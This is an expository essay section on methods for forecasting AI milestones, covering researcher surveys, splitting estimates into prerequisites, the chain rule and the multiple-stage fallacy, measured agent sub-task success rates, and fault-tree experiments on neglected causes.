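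Research judgment is an important prerequisite in forecasts of automated AI development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train models effectively where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. They find it harder where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models lack this capability, but one round of testing cannot show how fast they are improving. A forecaster might assume that judgment will improve as fast as coding after some delay, but would have to guess how long the delay will be.

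### How experts' dates have fared

Large surveys of AI researchers provide the longest record of dates estimated by judgment. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Random groups of at least 24 researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that repeated much of the first, and analyses the answers of 296 researchers.

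The form of the question affects the answer. Some respondents gave the probability of an event within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. Others gave the number of years until the event was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Although both forms ask about the same beliefs, the second group expected human-level AI considerably sooner. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 57%, but that figure is a coefficient of −0.57 in a regression predicting the logarithm of the waiting time, which corresponds to a wait about 43% shorter. They caution that none of their regression results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

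The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three numbers, then combined the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two parameters that describe a curve, and re-analysed the 2016 answers in the same way. The table gives the date by which each milestone was 50% likely, with fractions of a year as decimals.

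| Milestone | 2016 survey, averaged probabilities | 2016 survey, median parameters | 2019 survey, median parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2020.1 | 2021.4 | Not asked |
| Win at Atari games | 2025.3 | 2033.7 | 2024.3 |
| Write Python code | 2024.7 | 2031.4 | 2028.3 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049.5 | 2058.8 | 2034.1 |
| Do well in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050.3 | 2059.9 | 2030.6 |

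For Atari games, the two methods produce dates more than eight years apart from the same answers. Anyone who uses a published survey date for a prerequisite therefore also adopts the surveyors' choice of method.

Zhang and colleagues count two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by the start of 2022. The poker program Pluribus beat top players in July 2019, one or two years ahead of the dates forecast in 2016. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, which was 5 or 14 years early, depending on the method, and about four years ahead of the date researchers had given months before.

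Milestones that arrive early are the first that anyone can check, so these two cases may make researchers look more cautious than they are. A fairer test compares how many milestones were expected by a certain date with how many arrived. The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.9 milestones would arrive by January 2022, and two did. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.7, and one did. Neither difference is statistically significant. By this count researchers were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, even though their forecasts for Atari were far too late.

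The wording of the 2016 survey makes scoring harder. Respondents estimated when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that a well-resourced laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to, and nobody can observe that directly. In the 2019 survey, respondents instead estimated when someone would achieve the milestone and make it public.

In January 2026 Cotra, who works with the data, combined a trend with judgment to predict the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she thought the forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small, since the work week that Faisal reports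 for Astra would be at about her 80th percentile with a month of the year left.

### Dates for parts and wholes that do not fit together

If researchers derived their dates for human-level AI from dates for its parts, those who expect the parts later should also expect human-level AI later. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 782 milestone forecasts from 266 respondents. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Comparing respondents on the same milestone, they estimated how the logarithm of the expected wait for the milestone varied with the logarithm of the expected wait for human-level AI. The coefficient was 0.067, with a standard error of 0.165 (p = 0.695). By this estimate, someone who expects human-level AI to take twice as long expects the milestone to take only about 5% longer,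 whereas a coefficient of 1 would mean twice as long.

The weak link makes it unlikely that disagreement about these milestones explains much of the disagreement about human-level AI, which probably comes from something else, perhaps capabilities that the survey did not list. However, each respondent judged only three milestones, and careless answers would hide a real connection. The weak link also doesn't prove that anyone is inconsistent, because two people can agree about when AI will fold laundry and disagree about what remains to be done afterwards.

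The changes between surveys show the same pattern. From 2016 to 2019, researchers moved their forecasts earlier for 13 of 18 comparable milestones, including the Putnam competition by 29 years and the bestseller by 25, even though the 2019 wording was more demanding. Over the same period, their date for human-level AI barely changed, going from 2058 to 2060, even though its new definition was easier to satisfy.

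Changing the question about the whole produces a larger mismatch. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked a random subset the same question about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be little or no later than the first. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability after 45 years for tasks and after 122 years for occupations.

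The answers about single jobs are just as hard to reconcile. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave 30 years for all tasks but 109 years for the job of AI researcher. Those who had studied in North America gave 74 and 124 years. Taken literally, these answers mean that machines would do everything better than people decades before they could do AI research. The phrase "every task" may make people think of typical tasks, while a named occupation may make them think of its hardest parts. If so, a forecaster who spells out the prerequisites may get a later date than one who asks about the milestone as a whole, even when both ask the same experts.

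The gap persisted in the 2023 edition of the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which 2,778 researchers gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a difference of 69 years. Both dates had been much later a year earlier, at 2060 and 2164.

### Does splitting a quantity improve the estimate?

The surveys show that splitting a question changes the answer, but they don't show which answer is more accurate. Psychologists have tested this accuracy question using quantities whose true values they could look up.

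Splitting an estimate into parts can help because errors in different parts partly cancel. Suppose a direct estimate of a quantity is typically wrong by a factor of 10, but the quantity is also the product of three parts, and estimates of each part are typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2^√3, or 3.3. But if the direct estimate was only wrong by a factor of 2, the same split makes it worse. And if all three errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 8.

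MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?*, found a pattern that fits this arithmetic. In two earlier studies that they re-analysed, splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were both extreme, such as very large numbers, and highly uncertain, but not on six other problems. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made the other estimates less accurate.

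*Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) examined probability distributions instead of single numbers. Distributions are closer to AI forecasts, which usually give a range of dates. Splitting a question into parts improved neither the accuracy of the estimates nor their calibration (how well the stated probabilities matched the true values).

A date for an AI milestone is very uncertain but not extreme in MacGregor and Armstrong's sense. People have some sense of the difference between 5 years and 50, but much less of the difference between a billion and a trillion. Their results therefore support splitting an estimate of the computing power needed to train a system more than they support splitting a date. Splitting is most promising when the forecaster knows much more about the parts than about the whole, such as when one part has a measured trend. Splitting also had an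 advantage in the experiments because each quantity could be calculated from its parts by simple arithmetic, whereas nobody has such a formula for the date of an AI milestone such as a superhuman coder.

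## How the estimates are combined

The chain rule gives the probability that all the prerequisites are met by multiplying their probabilities, each conditional on all the earlier ones. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the events influence one another. If the estimates are correct, the order doesn't change the result, so a forecaster can put wars before chip factories or after them.

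The factors are hard to estimate. For the second, the forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first prerequisite has arrived by the deadline, then judge how likely the second prerequisite is in that world. By the tenth, the forecaster has to assume that nine prerequisites have been met, and that world may look quite unlike the one they expect. Suppose someone doubts that AI systems will complete month-long coding projects by the end of 2028, and now has to assume that they do. Success with large codebases then becomes more likely for two reasons. The two skills overlap, so progress on one brings some progress on the other. In the assumed world, the forecaster was also too pessimistic about one capability, and may well have been too pessimistic about others, even if progress on one does not help the others.

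### Items that arrive or fail together

In the earlier case, three prerequisites each have a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline. If they are independent, the chance that all three arrive is 12.5%. If they always arrive or fail together, the second and third factors are 100% and the chance is 50%. If two of them rule each other out, the chance is zero. A forecaster who knows only the three separate probabilities can therefore conclude only that the answer lies between 0 and 50%.

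Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of the three items has a 90% chance of arriving, independently of the others. If it is slow, each has a 10% chance. Each item's overall chance is still 50%, so the first factor is 50%. But the arrival of the first item is strong evidence that progress is fast, and raises the probability of fast progress from 50% to 90%. The second factor is then

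0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Once two items have arrived, fast progress is almost 99% likely and the third factor is 89%. The product of the three factors is 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% that comes from treating the items as independent. This ratio grows with the length of the list. For ten such items the correct probability is 17.4%, but treating them as independent gives 0.1%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of this problem in safety tests of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Suppose one hidden factor, favourable with probability r, determines whether all of an agent's attempts succeed. Each of two steps then succeeds with probability r when tested separately, and the agent completes both with probability r, not r². If r is 1%, multiplying the two probabilities gives an estimate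 100 times too low.

Dependence between steps causes less error when the forecaster adds durations. The average total is the sum of the average durations whether or not the steps are related, but the spread changes. If two steps each have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 months, the standard deviation of their total is about 14 months when the steps are independent and 20 months when a slow first step always means an equally slow second one. If the steps are related in this way, drawing each duration separately makes the forecast look more certain than it should. Sums can go wrong in other ways too. For example, the 2025 superhuman coder model had an error in how it handled AI's speed-up of research.

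### More than one route

A product covers only the worlds in which every listed item comes true. If the milestone can also arrive in another way, the forecaster needs a second formula:

P(milestone) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) − P(both routes).

If two independent routes each have a 12.5% chance of opening, the chance that at least one opens is 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.016, or 23.4%. Routes that depend on the same breakthrough tend to open together, so the second adds less to the total. If they always open together, the total stays at 12.5%.

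A second route matters most when the first looks very unlikely. An independent route with a 3% chance raises a forecast of 50% only to 51.5%, but it raises a forecast of 0.4% to 3.4%. A forecaster whose product is tiny therefore has to be very confident that no other route exists. An allowance for missing routes raises the forecast, unlike the usual remainder, which lowers it to account for missing prerequisites.

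### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their forecast for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's milestone, which they call transformative AGI, also requires the AI to be in use on a large scale. The table gives all ten steps and their estimates for 2100.

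| Step | By 2043, given earlier steps | Running product | By 2100, given earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | Left out |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
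| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |
| Total | | 0.4% | 41% |

The exact product for 2043 is 0.3996%, so the arithmetic is right.

Several steps are themselves calculated from smaller estimates. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe conflict and about a 75% chance that such a conflict would push the milestone past 2042, which multiply to a 30% chance of derailment. For pandemics, they combined a 95% chance of avoiding delay from natural ones with the same chance for engineered ones. For economic depression, they assumed that there was a 10% chance of one within 20 years and that half of all depressions would cause too long a delay.

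The lowest estimate, 16% for running costs, has a more detailed basis. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. It would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and AGI could close that gap only if it needed far less computation than a brain does. They thought this possible, because their 80% range for the computation AGI needs runs from a ten-thousandth of the brain's to ten thousand times as much.

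Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers. A reader who thinks a step is unnecessary can set it to 100%. If several steps are so closely related that they would succeed or fail together, the reader can keep the least likely one and set the rest to 100%. They say it is still hard to get a total above 10%. Doubling every software and hardware probability, capped at 100%, and removing the steps on regulation and AI-caused delay brings the total to 14%.

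### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that forecasts of this kind tend to be too low, a problem he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the standard example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

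By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, the original 2% may have been reasonable, because many people were surprised by Trump's success. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have no better than even odds at each of the last two. Using the markets' 75% for those two stages would have raised the original forecast to 4.7%.

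This incomplete conditioning is the first of three causes in Yudkowsky's account. Forecasters imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded but don't adjust their estimates for the later stages enough. Second, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. Third, they neglect alternative routes, and so treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

The chain rule holds despite these points. If every factor is correct, the product is exactly the probability that all the listed events happen. A very small answer can be correct too, since many outcomes that depend on ten uncertain events are unlikely. Critics have to show which factor is too low or which step is unnecessary. One famous failure can't establish how often forecasts in stages come out too low. People remember Silver's forecast because Trump won, and even a well-judged 2% chance comes true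 one time in fifty.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the Trump forecast and argue that they have avoided its mistakes. They reply that their steps allow for alternative routes because they don't presuppose any particular algorithm. They acknowledge one strong assumption, that AGI will run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. They also point out that conditioning on the earlier steps changes several of their estimates. They think factories and power plants will be built much faster in a world that is close to transformative AGI, but they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war and engineered pandemics there.

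Finally, they defend the framework by citing its 41% forecast for 2100 as evidence that it is not rigged to produce low numbers. That forecast shows that the formula can give a high answer when the inputs are high, but not that the inputs for 2043 are right.

### Which objections hold against the ten steps

Most of the reduction to 0.4% comes from the five technical steps, whose probabilities are between 16% and 60%. Reluctance to use high probabilities explains very little of it. Three of the ten estimates are 90% or higher, and raising all three to 100% would increase the result only to 0.52%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also willing to use high probabilities in their forecast for 2100, where they gave seven of nine steps at least 90%.

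The objection about conditioning is stronger. Much of the estimated probability of war comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But the forecaster has to estimate that probability for a world on course for a massive increase in chip production, and much of the new capacity might be outside Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also acknowledge in a footnote that some steps might be better estimated in a different order. For instance, a forecaster could estimate chip production assuming no war occurs.

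The technical steps are also closely related. Better algorithms would probably make AGI cheaper to run, quicker to learn and better at controlling robots. The paper's own advice for steps that stand or fall together shows how much this could matter. Keeping the 16% for running costs and setting the other four technical steps to 100% gives

0.16 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.060.

Extreme dependence among the technical steps would raise the forecast fifteenfold, to 6%. Even if all ten steps succeeded or failed together, the forecast could not exceed 16%, the estimate for the cost step, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. A higher forecast would require a higher probability for that step or another route to the milestone.

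Commenters proposed other routes. One, replying to the forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, argued that AI could first automate research and development, which would then drive the automation of physical work. They also expected AI to be transformative long before it learns as quickly as people do. Removing the learning step raises the forecast from 0.4% to 1.0%. The robot step is harder to remove because the milestone includes physical work, but if automated research would soon produce good robots, that step's 60% probability is too low.

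Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will speed up progress so much before the milestone arrives. They point out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and that computers help engineers design better computers, yet these feedbacks took decades to transform the economy. They add that a shortage of intelligent people does not hold back research, since only a tiny fraction of the millions of smart people alive work on AI or semiconductors. METR's finding that AI models have sped up AI development at Anthropic is evidence against their view of software progress, but much weaker evidence about chip factories and power stations, which take years to build however good the software is.

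The list is also one-sided. It contains five events that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track, such as a government race to build AGI or an investment boom. The technical estimates could already allow for such events. If they don't, the omission matters a great deal, because even an unlikely second route to AGI can make a forecast as low as 0.4% several times higher.

Neglected routes and incomplete conditioning are good reasons to raise the forecast from 0.4% to a few per cent, but not to the top of the judges' range. A much higher forecast also requires a higher probability for the running-cost step. Raising that step to 80% gives a total of only 2% on its own, but 15% if the five technical steps also succeed or fail together. An estimation error and a combination error could therefore hide each other in this forecast, because correcting only one of them still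 gives a low number.

### Multiplying measured probabilities

Nobody can check the 0.4% before 2043, but researchers can compare a product of probabilities with the actual success rate on tasks that an AI agent attempts many times. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues did this in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), for a technique that Phuong and colleagues had proposed earlier that year to test whether AI agents have dangerous capabilities. The technique splits a task into sub-tasks, measures how often the agent passes each one after passing the previous one, and multiplies these pass rates.

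Splitting a task into sub-tasks helps when success is rare. If an agent completes a task 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that a hundred full attempts will include no successes. But if the task consists of two sub-tasks that the agent passes 10% of the time each, a hundred attempts at each will almost certainly include some successes. Højmark and colleagues proved that, with the same number of samples for each estimate, the product of the sub-task estimates never has a higher variance than the estimate from full attempts, provided the task is a chain of necessary sub-tasks.

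The technique was tested on ten tasks, including writing short programs, analysing a data file and solving logic puzzles. Each task had two to eight sub-tasks and used one of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. The agent made 100 full attempts at each task, then 100 attempts at each of its sub-tasks. From the second sub-task on, each attempt started from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous sub-task.

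Højmark and colleagues then graded the full attempts in two ways. Under the strict rule, the agent had to submit the right answer to every sub-task in the right order. Under the outcome rule, only the final answer counted. The table shows five of the tasks and the average for all ten.

| Task | Sub-tasks | Product of sub-task rates | Full attempts, strict rule | Full attempts, outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
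| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 2 | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon gas | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Keep doubling a number | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of all ten | | 44% | 46% | 58% |

Multiplying worked well under the strict rule. The measured success rate fell outside the product's 97.5% confidence interval only for the task in the first row. Under the outcome rule, it fell outside for seven of the ten tasks, and the product was too low in all seven.

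This comparison separates causes that are hard to tell apart in a forecast. Højmark and colleagues measured success on each sub-task after the agent had succeeded on the previous ones, so the gap between the product and the outcome-based rate can't be explained by a failure to imagine those earlier successes or by a dislike of high probabilities. On average, 12 of the gap's 14 percentage points come from attempts that reached the right final answer without meeting the strict rule. Some of those agents may have failed to submit an intermediate answer, and others may have found a different route to the solution, the kind of route that Yudkowsky describes forecasters neglecting.

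The tasks were small and the models are now old, but the direction of the error probably carries over to harder tasks. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose sub-tasks follow one another closely, which favours multiplying the probabilities. Open-ended work often has no fixed order. For example, a programmer with several bugs to fix can start with any of them. The experiment can't measure how large the error would be in a forecast of an AI milestone, where the probabilities are judgments and the event is the arrival of a capability rather than success in one attempt.

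A second technique in the same paper, by Phuong and colleagues, unintentionally shows what happens when no factor can be high. An expert looks through the agent's possible next actions, starting with the one the model gives the highest probability, and picks the first that seems useful. If the expert picks action number i, the technique multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the factor is one half even when the first action is good. GPT-3.5 completed the doubling task in 96% of attempts, but the technique's estimate was 0.4%, the product of eight factors of one half. Each easy step halved the estimate, although it hardly affected the agent's chance of success.

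### Later evidence on chains of sub-tasks

Other results suggest that multiplying probabilities can describe AI performance fairly well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, re-examined the data behind METR's time horizons and found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task explains the agents' results on longer tasks. Under this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord takes this as a sign that longer tasks contain more sub-tasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He leaves open whether the pattern holds for other sets of tasks.

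METR's measurements fit Ord's model only roughly. With a constant failure rate, the horizon at 80% success should be about a third of the horizon at 50%, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. This is possibly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent that has got through the first hour is probably working on an easier task, so it is more likely to get through the second hour than it was to get through the first. The example of fast and slow progress has the same kind of dependence, and ignoring it makes the product too low for long tasks.

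An agent can succeed at most of the separate steps in a task and still almost never complete the whole task. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports results from AstaBench, which includes research tasks that run from collecting data to writing a report. Even agents that completed about 70% of the steps on average hardly ever completed every required step of a task. The two best agents, one of them using Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 3% of tasks, and the rest never did. If a task had eight independent steps, each with a 70% success rate, an agent would complete all of them about 6% of the time. But an average step rate is a poor number to multiply, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on seven steps and never on the eighth also averages 70%, yet would never complete the task. The benchmark's count of complete successes resembles the strict rule in the 2024 experiment,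 so a task with a skipped required step does not count as a success.

The calculation also depends on what happens when an agent fails partway through a task and tries again. It may have to start over, or it may keep its progress and retry only the sub-task it failed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four sub-tasks, each of which an agent has failed ten times out of ten in testing. They calculate how many more attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The calculation assumes that the agent cannot skip a sub-task or find another route, and these assumptions caused problems in the 2024 experiment.

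AI research mostly resembles the second case, because researchers who have found a useful algorithm don't have to find it again after a failed robotics project. A forecaster should therefore multiply the chances that each prerequisite arrives before the deadline, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do. Multiplying the chances that one particular project achieves each prerequisite would instead estimate that project's chance of achieving them all, which is far lower.

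## What lists leave out

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the listed prerequisites assumes that every unlisted one is certain to arrive. The forecaster can lower the result to allow for omissions, but needs some idea of how much is missing. Psychologists have tested how well people judge this by giving them incomplete lists and asking how much the lists leave out.

### The car that fails to start

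*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the best-known experiments, which used an engineering diagram called a fault tree. The tree starts from a failure, in this case a car that won't start, and branches into possible causes, which can branch into more specific ones. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

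In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) asked participants to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group of students saw the full tree. A second group's tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third group's left out the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers warned all three groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. They later gave the full tree and the first pruned tree to professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

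The table shows the average percentage of delays that each group attributed to each branch.

| Branch | 93 students, full tree | 29 students, first pruned tree | 26 students, second pruned tree | 13 mechanics, full tree | 16 mechanics, first pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Removed | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Removed | 35.7 | 10.8 | Removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Removed | 9.6 | About 23 |
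| Ignition system | 14.4 | Removed | 34.3 | 24.8 | Removed |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | Removed | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Removed | 7.3 | 2.5 | Removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

The last row adds the removed branches' shares to the original share for "all other problems". Students who saw the first pruned tree should have raised that share from 7.8% to 46.8%, but they raised it only to 14.0%. They moved 16% of the missing probability to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. Students who saw the second pruned tree moved 28% of the missing probability to "all other problems", and the mechanics moved 41%.

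The students with the first pruned tree answered almost as if the missing causes didn't exist. If starting, ignition and mischief problems never happened, and the other causes kept their relative sizes, the battery would account for 43.2% of delays, the fuel system for 31.6%, the engine for 12.4% and everything else for 12.8%. The students' averages were all within 1.2 percentage points of these figures.

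The mechanics did noticeably better than the students, but with only 29 mechanics across two groups, the size of their advantage is uncertain. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics still gave "all other problems" less than half of its correct share, even though they dealt with the subject every working day.

A second study produced the same results. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete list therefore affected people's overall estimate as well as how they divided it among causes.

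Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when the tree split it into two, although adding detail within branches had little effect.

The "correct" shares in the table come from the people who saw the full tree, not from records of actual breakdowns. The experiments show that the groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. People who saw the full tree may have overestimated some causes because the tree listed them.

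### Why "all other problems" gets too little

*An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (Dubé-Rioux and Russo, 1988) reported a similar shortfall among hospitality managers. The title refers to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. On this explanation, people don't think of ignition trouble unless the tree mentions it, so they give it no weight.

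Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared this explanation with two others. One was that it can be ambiguous where a cause belongs. If the tree has no starting branch, someone who thinks of a loose cable between the battery and the starter may count it as a battery problem. Some of the probability that seems to disappear would then have moved to another branch for a sensible reason. The other was credibility, since people may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, and so assign little probability to the others.

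If people neglect missing items only because they trust an expert who made the list, the experiments have little bearing on forecasters who write their own. Russo and Kolzow tested this explanation by varying the credibility of the tree's cover story. They also observed separately which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into branches. Participants had clear ideas about what makes a tree credible, but credibility explained none of the shortfall. Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity worsened it where the tree's designer could not remove the ambiguity.

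Availability, or how easily something comes to mind, can affect both a forecaster's list and the allowance for "other". A forecaster who doesn't think of coordination between AI agents will leave it off the list, and probably won't think of it when deciding how large that allowance should be.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general account of these effects. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

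P(H rather than A) = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A)).

Support, written s, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" refer to the same event, but the longer description usually has more support because it names examples. Unpacking means replacing a short description with a list of its parts. People judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when the alternative is unpacked.

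The formula applies to the car experiments if we treat the full-tree percentages as measures of support. In the first pruned tree, the battery, fuel and engine branches have a combined support of 53.3. Students gave "all other problems" 14.0%, which implies a support of 8.7, because 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 53.3) = 14.0%. The same causes had a support of 46.8 when the tree named most of them, so removing the names reduced their support by a factor of 5.4. The same calculation gives a factor of 5.3 for the second pruned tree, which omitted an entirely different set of branches. For the mechanics the factor is 2.9, so expertise seems to have reduced the effect but not removed it.

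People might also assign a higher probability to a named possibility because they take the naming as a hint that it is important. Tversky and Koehler ruled out this explanation in one experiment by choosing the possibilities in an obviously arbitrary way. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

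Tversky and Koehler also found that people's estimates for the parts exceed their estimate for the whole by more when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Participants in the car experiments judged frequencies by dividing up 100 delays, so people could neglect missing items even more when they state forecasts as probabilities.

The theory doesn't describe every judgment. It implies that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its only alternative add up to 100%, and that those of the parts of a possibility add up to at least that of the whole. In experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues (*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*), some sums were too low and others too high. Unpacking should therefore raise an estimate in most cases, but not by a fixed amount.

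### Listing the steps of a task

Tasks are more like milestones than car faults are, because a person must complete every step of a task. People usually underestimate how long their tasks will take (the planning fallacy), perhaps partly because they overlook some steps.

Kruger and Evans tested this idea in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004) by having people list the parts of a task before predicting how long it would take. In one scenario, participants imagined having to get ready for a date. According to Moher's summary in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, people gave longer estimates when the task was split into steps, and the planning fallacy shrank.

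Later results are mixed. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to two surveys, one of which had them unpack a to-do list. Those workers unpacked the list, but the study found no evidence that this reduced the planning fallacy. One null result from an online survey is weak evidence against the effect, but it suggests that the effect is not strong enough to appear in every setting.

Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened estimates under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, such as traffic on the way to an appointment, but not under epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something that could in principle be known. This may explain some of the differences. Uncertainty about AI milestones is largely epistemic, because forecasters don't know what the remaining research problems require. If Carney is right, listing the steps to a milestone may do little to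 make a forecaster's date later. His result comes from a conference poster, and he had not yet tested whether unpacking brings estimates closer to actual completion times.

A longer estimate is more accurate only if the original was too short. Splitting a task into steps corrects for steps that would otherwise be forgotten, but a forecaster who rounds every small step up to a day or a month will overestimate the total time.

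### From car faults to prerequisites

The branches of the car tree are alternatives, and any one of them can stop the car. Prerequisites must all hold. The two structures are nevertheless closely related, because a milestone fails to arrive by a certain date if even one prerequisite is missing. A list of prerequisites is therefore a fault tree for the milestone's absence:

P(milestone does not arrive) = P(at least one prerequisite is missing).

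Forecasters who neglect unlisted causes of failure underestimate the chance of failure, as people did in the second car study, and so overestimate the chance of reaching the milestone.

The size of the error carries over less well to AI forecasts. The participants knew that the car had failed to start and divided a fixed total of 100 delays among the causes. In a forecast, nobody knows whether the milestone will be late, and several prerequisites may be missing at once. The researchers also removed 39% to 53% of the total probability from the students' trees, and a real list may omit much less. But they removed only familiar problems that a mechanic would recognise immediately, while some prerequisites for an AI milestone may be unknown to everyone. The experiments tested how well people allow for causes they could have remembered, and there is no reason to expect people to do better with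 causes they have never encountered.

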